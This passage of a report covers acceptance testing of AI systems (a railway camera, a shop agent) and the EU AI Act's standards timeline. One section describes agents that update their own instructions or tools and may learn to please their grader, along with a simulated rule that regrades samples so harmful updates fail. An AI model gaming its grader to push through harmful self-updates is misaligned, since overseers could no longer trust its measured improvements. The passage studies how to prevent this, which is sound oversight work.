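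A case study by Lee and colleagues shows that an acceptance limit can be ambiguous. In a pilot, a language model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, the two reviewers' scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the model and 3.0% without it, and the limit was 5%. If 5% is the highest permitted rate of inconsistency, the process with the model meets it. But they also define the limit as a margin on the difference between the two processes. Under that definition, the rate could rise from 3% to 8% and still count as "no worse".

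### How a decision goes wrong

A dishonest or careless acceptance decision can look the same as a sound one in the final report. The difference shows in records that somebody kept at the time:

| What went wrong | How it may show | The record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moved a threshold after seeing results | The threshold lies just below the measured value, or the definition of an encounter has changed | A dated copy of every criterion, held outside the project since before the test |
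| Someone reused test data | A failed version's successor passes the same test easily but does worse on new encounters | A log of which version faced which encounters, and who saw the results |
| Test data leaked into training | Recall is much higher at the test sites than elsewhere | A list of all training recordings, with place and time |
| Someone waived a criterion without a reason | "Temporary" waivers keep getting renewed | A register with the result, reason, safeguard, approver and expiry date of each waiver |

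A supplier can reuse test data without intending to cheat. For example, if a version misses six people in 628 encounters, the supplier might add recordings of those six to the training data. If the new version then detects the person in all 628 encounters, it may have learned to detect crouching people better, or only to recognise these six. The list of recordings needs places and times as well as file names, because file names alone would not reveal a leak if the supplier had filmed its own recordings beside the test team.

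A railway that installs the camera in May could reasonably waive the snow criterion until November, provided that the system switches off if it snows. The entry in the register lets later readers judge the reason, and because the waiver expires, somebody has to decide again before winter.

Separate teams also make these faults less likely. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires government agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data, keep testers and developers somewhat independent of each other, and document testing decisions. It also tells agencies to define thresholds for systems whose outputs vary, but lets them choose the values.

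### Acceptance after retraining or drift

Acceptance applies to one version in one set of conditions. Retraining produces a new version and can alter every weight in the network, so the railway has to recheck all the criteria that depend on the model. A change to the alarm's volume might require only a new test with drivers.

A retrained version needs to meet the original criteria on fresh encounters and lose no more than a fixed amount of performance, for example 0.3 percentage points of recall, compared with the version first accepted. Testers can still reject a version for new misses on the old encounters, but they can't use good results there to justify accepting it. They should also count gains and losses separately, because a version that fixes five old misses and introduces five new ones has the same recall but may have become dangerous for people who were safe before.

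The limit has to refer to a fixed version, as the earlier example of five small losses showed. After some years that version may be obsolete, and the railway will want to replace it as the reference. Lonkar treats the replacement as a test in its own right, with its own permitted loss. The largest total loss is then:

total loss = limit for the current update + sum of the losses permitted at each change of reference

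If the limit allows recall to fall by 0.3 points and each of four changes allows a further 0.2, recall could fall by 1.1 points in total. Adding these figures is valid only if the measure and the mix of conditions stay the same throughout.

A buyer may not know that a system has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model whose owner can update it without notice. The shop could require advance notice in its contract and run a small fixed set of conversations every day to catch unannounced changes.

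Performance can also drift while the system stays the same. Trees may grow over a signal, workers may get jackets in a new colour, or more people may start crossing the line at night. The railway should monitor the same measure it used for acceptance, which is encounters with a timely alarm. It should do this using drivers' reports and reviewed recordings rather than the camera's own log.

With 200 encounters a year, monitoring is a weak way to detect a rise in the miss rate. Suppose the railway investigates whenever it finds five or more misses in a year. A system that misses exactly 1% would trigger an investigation about one year in 20. If the rate doubled to 2%, the chance of an investigation within the first year would be only 37%, although it would be 97% if the rate rose to 5%. The railway should also watch for signs that appear sooner, such as alarms that come only just in time or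 a change in the share of encounters at night. Lonkar treats a shift in conditions as a reason to reassess the system, but warns that a shift detector can miss subtle changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect safety. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A railway could similarly agree that the supplier may retrain the model on new recordings from the same line under a fixed protocol, while a new type of camera or a higher speed would require a full acceptance test.

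### Updates that an agent makes to itself

An agent can propose changes to its own instructions, memory or tools far more often than a supplier retrains a camera model, and it may learn to please whatever grades it. Lonkar's rule of November 2026 adds several steps for this case:

1. Freeze the proposed update, so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it during the test.
2. Draw fresh test cases that played no part in producing it.
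3. Have a more trustworthy procedure, such as a program or a panel of people, regrade a separate fresh sample, and measure how much the everyday grader exaggerates the improvement.
4. Apply the rule on main measures, protected abilities and mandatory checks.
5. Run the update on a small share of real work, with conditions for stopping agreed beforehand, before making it permanent.

Step 3 enters the calculation as a deduction:

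lower bound on the improvement = measured improvement − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [measured exaggeration + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

Here n is the number of test cases, m is the number that both procedures grade, and e and c are the shares of the error risk. The two square roots allow for sampling error.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, about half of them harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, and an update needed an improvement of at least 0.05 to pass. When the grader overstated a harmful update's effect by 0.25, the update appeared to raise the score by 0.15. For the first update in a series, with 20,000 cases of each kind, the bound without step 3 is typically 0.150 − 0.022 = 0.128, so the update passes. Step 3 subtracts a further 0.294, which lowers the bound to −0.166, and the update fails. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of the 3,000 series without step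 3, and in none with it.

The correction depends on a good sample of regraded cases. In another simulation, the regraded cases showed an exaggeration of 0.05 when the real figure was 0.25, and every series accepted a harmful update. With 5,000 cases of each kind, the rule also rejected between a quarter and a half of the useful updates.

These are simulations, and Lonkar has not tried the rule on a real agent. The rule may require too many test cases to be practical. Reliably confirming an improvement 0.10 above the threshold on just one of the three measures takes up to 84,564 cases for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth. For the first update, 67,651 of those cases need both kinds of grading. A shop could manage this if a program checked the order records, but not if staff had to read the conversations. The order of the steps is still useful with smaller samples and weaker guarantees.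 Restoring the old version doesn't bring back refunds that the new one has already paid, so a limit on payments should apply during step 5.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and whether it supplies numbers

The EU's AI Act requires part of this practice for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, providers must test against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the American plan.

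The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists safety components in transport among high-risk uses. But these articles would probably apply to the camera only indirectly, because the Act leaves equipment covered by EU railway law to that law, which has to take the Act's requirements into account.

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules and cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

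Those standards are supposed to define what "appropriate" means in practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission requested standards, listing accuracy and robustness separately. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

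By late October 2026, the European Parliament counted one harmonised standard, with the rest still in development:

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised, October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |

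EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as translating legal requirements into verifiable processes. A certificate could therefore show that a supplier has a procedure for setting and testing thresholds, but not that the supplier's camera finds 99% of people.

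The accuracy and robustness draft matters most for acceptance criteria. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the national version of the draft, describes its requirements as high-level and horizontal (applying across sectors). The comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026. Such a standard is unlikely to state a recall figure for any particular product, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so providers still have to choose and justify their thresholds.

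Outsiders have had little view of how the standards committee works. A non-governmental organisation complained about the lack of public access to the committee's agendas and minutes, and about who sits on it, to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

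*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudsman Anjinho had nevertheless asked for more openness in how the standards are drafted. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but has not ruled on the minutes or the lists of participants. A railway or a passenger group may therefore be able to read the final accuracy standard but not find out why the committee chose its measures.
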